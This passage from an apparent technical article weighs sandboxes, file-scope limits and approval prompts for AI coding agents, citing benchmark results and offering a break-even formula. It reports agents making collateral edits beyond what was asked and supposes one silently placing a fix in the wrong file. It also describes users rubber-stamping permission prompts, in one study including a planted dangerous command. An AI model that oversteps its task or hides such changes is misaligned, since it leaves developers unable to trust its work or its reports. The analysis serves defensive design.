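| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | +35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points. With only three runs per task, small differences between pairs may be due to chance.

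Some of these failures were unavoidable because seven tasks are impossible at the strictest level. Six of those require writing to a read-only directory, for example to install a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The researchers found at least one solution within the limits for each of the other 82 tasks, and the next table covers only those 82.

| Level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
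|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Of the 7.4 points lost, 5.6 came with the ordinary user account and 1.8 with the remaining restrictions. But an ordinary account usually can't write to system directories either, so limits on writing may also explain part of the 5.6 points.

The agents hardly ever gave up sooner. About 59% of the extra failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions, so the team usually got a long run with no usable result. Davidovich and colleagues also compared successful runs by the same pair on the same task and found that the strictest level added 13% to the time, 14% to the number of tool calls and 26% to the tokens.

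To find out what the money was spent on, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per level on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both, but success fell sharply on only one, from 90% to 29%. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source. An agent that knew about the limits from the start might waste less effort, but the experiment didn't test that.

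### Predicting the friction before an agent runs

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, a script known to solve it. The researchers ran these scripts at the strictest level, without an agent. The scripts still worked for 50 of the 82 solvable tasks. The researchers had to write new solutions for the other 32, often because the original installed packages as root or downloaded something from a blocked site.

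| | Script still works (50 tasks) | Script fails (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' success, control | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents' success, strictest | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Mean cost, compared with control | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The 32 tasks account for 83.5% of the extra failures. They were barely harder than the others at the control level, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. If a script still works, at least one ordinary way to solve the task remains available. When the script fails, an agent that tries the same approach runs into the same problem and has to find another way.

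A software team has its own reference solutions in the form of past fixes. Earlier, this meant counting the changed files that a list would have left out. Replaying the fix inside the sandbox tests more, because it also reveals a test suite that can't write its own files. If `a1b2c3d` is the commit that contains the fix, the commands for the `dates-only` profile in Codex are:

```bash
git clone ~/shop ~/shop-replay && cd ~/shop-replay
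git switch --detach a1b2c3d^
git diff a1b2c3d^ a1b2c3d > /tmp/fix.patch
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile dates-only \
  sh -c 'git apply /tmp/fix.patch && pytest'
```

The copy has to be outside `/tmp`, because the profile makes everything in `/tmp` writable. For the time-zone fix, the original profile should block the change to `export.py`, and the developer would learn of the problem without using any tokens. The replay tests only the route a person took, so an agent may still take a different route or run into a different obstacle.

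### The price of a narrow list

Boundary-Bench doesn't measure how a task scope affects failures, token use or interruptions. Its strictest level combines limits on the network, privileges and files, and the researchers don't separate their effects. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records at that level, 500 hit a network block and 283 a privilege block, but only 158 hit a read-only directory, once each. The agents could also still write to `/app` and `/workspace`, the directories where they worked. At the shop, the equivalent would be protecting the operating system while letting the agent edit the whole repository.

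*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closer to measuring a task scope. It tests PORTICO, a system that checks each tool call against a written contract for the task. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout option to `src/api.py` and pass it on to `src/serialization.py`. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py` and its test, and has to request access to `src/serialization.py`, which corresponds to `export.py` in the shop.

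Santos-Grueiro designed 37 tasks in which the work legitimately crosses the initial boundary. The model Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted each task five times under each arrangement.

| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed narrow scope | 21% | 100% |
| Narrow scope, with more on request | 87% | 100% |

The fixed scope prevented the straying that occurred in 8% of the open runs, but the completion rate fell by 76 percentage points. Letting the agent request more access recovered most of that loss. Some of the remaining failures occurred because a grant was too narrow or the contract offered no way to request what the agent needed.

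The 21% would be a poor estimate for ordinary bug fixes, because Santos-Grueiro chose tasks that cross the boundary, the contract restricted reading as well as writing, and the agent had only six steps per task. A limit on edits alone should do less damage, since the agent can still read `export.py` and report what it needs. PORTICO approved requests automatically, without involving a person, when they matched a rule in the contract, so the 87% doesn't account for the burden of interrupting anyone.

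A list causes much less trouble when it is right from the start. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) had a model predict which files and commands a task would need, using only the request and the names of the project's files. On five Python repair tasks, with nobody available to approve additions, agents completed 68 of 75 runs under the predicted limits, and between 68 and 72 under each of three looser arrangements. The researchers built the system to stop prompt injection and planted an attack in every run, so this isn't a clean test of ordinary work. But the result agrees with the earlier trial by Do and colleagues, in which a correct scope didn't increase failures.

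Comparisons like these are still rare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate narrow permissions. It argues for measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

The choice of tools can also affect token costs. Claude Code's editing tools run outside the sandbox, so a developer might disable them and make the agent do everything through the sandboxed shell. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which the agent had to write a Python script for every edit. On 100 SWE-bench tasks, Claude's output tokens rose by 40%. Its total cost rose by 14%, which could be chance, while the cost of the same tasks in Codex fell by about 20%, so a developer would have to measure the effect in her own harness.

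### What approval prompts cost

Approval prompts take up developers' time, and NVIDIA warns that developers who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions may get used to doing so without review. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

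A controlled experiment is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to support its move to auto mode. The decline may also be partly because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later group.

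The experiment tested dangerous commands, which look much more suspicious than an unwanted paragraph in `README.md`. However, the harness can show an edit as a diff. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks diff previews and plans as the most informative things a harness can show a user, but most prompts in real products display only a raw command.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably just requests for a revision. Even so, people seem to engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with frequent questions about single actions.

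Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the protection. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

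### Why a wide boundary saves prompts and a narrow one adds them

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before most edits and commands. With the sandbox on, commands could run inside the boundary without a prompt, and Claude Code asked only when one needed to cross it. The reduction would be smaller for someone who uses auto mode today, because that mode already removes most prompts.

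With a boundary of this kind, the number of interruptions depends on how often the task requires going outside it. Suppose the shop's bug fix takes 30 commands and one edit to each of five files. These counts are invented, and the table assumes every command can run inside the sandbox.

| Arrangement | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Ask before every command and edit | 35 |
| Sandbox around the repository, edits allowed | 0 |
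| Same sandbox, but ask before editing anything except `parse.py` and `test_parse.py` | 3 |

The three prompts are for `export.py`, `format.py` and `README.md`. The developer can reduce them to one by denying edits to the last two outright. The agent then uses a few tokens on each refusal, but the developer isn't interrupted. Prompts are useful only for files that the developer might let the agent edit.

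A wide boundary around the whole repository also needs less upkeep because it stays the same from task to task. NVIDIA recommends letting agents write freely inside the workspace, except to configuration files, while always blocking critical files elsewhere and requiring case-by-case approval for most other actions. Even so, Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

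A wide boundary does not prevent collateral changes inside it. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, described agents that did more than asked while staying within the permitted workspace.

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Each mistake usually led to one retry. At that rate, a task with 35 actions would be wrongly blocked at least once about one time in seven. These interruptions are rare partly because edits inside the project skip the classifier.

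A narrow boundary can also interrupt work for reasons unrelated to the agent. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, any change outside the declared files was supposed to stop work. The main agent flagged 11 cases but stopped in only four, and only one of those four concerned a change by the agent carrying out the tasks.

### A break-even calculation

A limit saves time when it stops a change that somebody would otherwise have to find, judge and revert. It loses time when it blocks an edit that the task needs. Over a set of tasks, the net saving in minutes is:

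> S × r − B × w − c

S is the number of collateral changes the limit stops, and r is the review time saved on each. B is the number of needed edits it blocks, and w is the time lost on each. The last term, c, is the time spent writing and maintaining the limit.

Suppose reviewing and reverting a small collateral change takes three minutes, while a wrongly blocked edit takes twelve, because the developer has to notice the question, read the reason, add the file and get back to what she was doing. To save time, the limit then has to stop more than four collateral changes for every needed edit it blocks. In the shop, the list with only `parse.py` and `test_parse.py` stops two collateral changes and blocks one needed edit, so it loses six minutes, plus the time spent writing it. Adding `export.py` to the list avoids the blocked edit, so the list saves six minutes before counting the time spent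 writing it.

The next table applies the formula to twenty bug fixes, again with invented numbers. A wrongly blocked edit still costs twelve minutes.

| Limit | S | B | c | Net saving, r = 3 | Net saving, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules for documentation and finished modules | 12 | 1 | 10 | +14 | +98 |
| Task list written from the issue alone | 18 | 8 | 20 | −62 | +64 |
| Task list written after a search for callers | 17 | 2 | 40 | −13 | +106 |

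When collateral changes are small, only the deny rules save more time than they take. The lists stop more changes, but the developer has to write a new one for each task. If the agent rewrites whole functions, so that a typical collateral change takes ten minutes to review, all three limits save time, and the search for callers is worth the extra minute per task.

A blocked edit wastes more time in an unattended job, because the developer may find a failed run in the morning and have to start again. If she loses an hour that way, all three limits lose more time than they save when each review takes three minutes. When each review takes ten minutes, the deny rules still save 50 minutes and the list based on callers saves 10, but the list written from the issue alone loses more than five hours.

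The formula leaves out tokens because they probably matter less than the developer's time. In Boundary-Bench, Grok 4.5 had the largest average increase in token cost, about 87 cents per task. If a developer's time costs a dollar a minute, that is less than the cost of one minute.

Two other omissions could matter more. A reviewer may overlook a collateral change that a limit would have stopped, and the resulting bug could take far longer than ten minutes to fix. A limit can also lead to errors. If it blocks a fix and the agent puts the fix in the wrong file without saying so, the developer loses no time to an interruption, but the export is wrong.

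After a few weeks, a team can replace the invented values with its own. It can find S and B by sorting the refused edits in its log into needed and unneeded, and roughly estimate r and w by timing a handful of reviews and interruptions.
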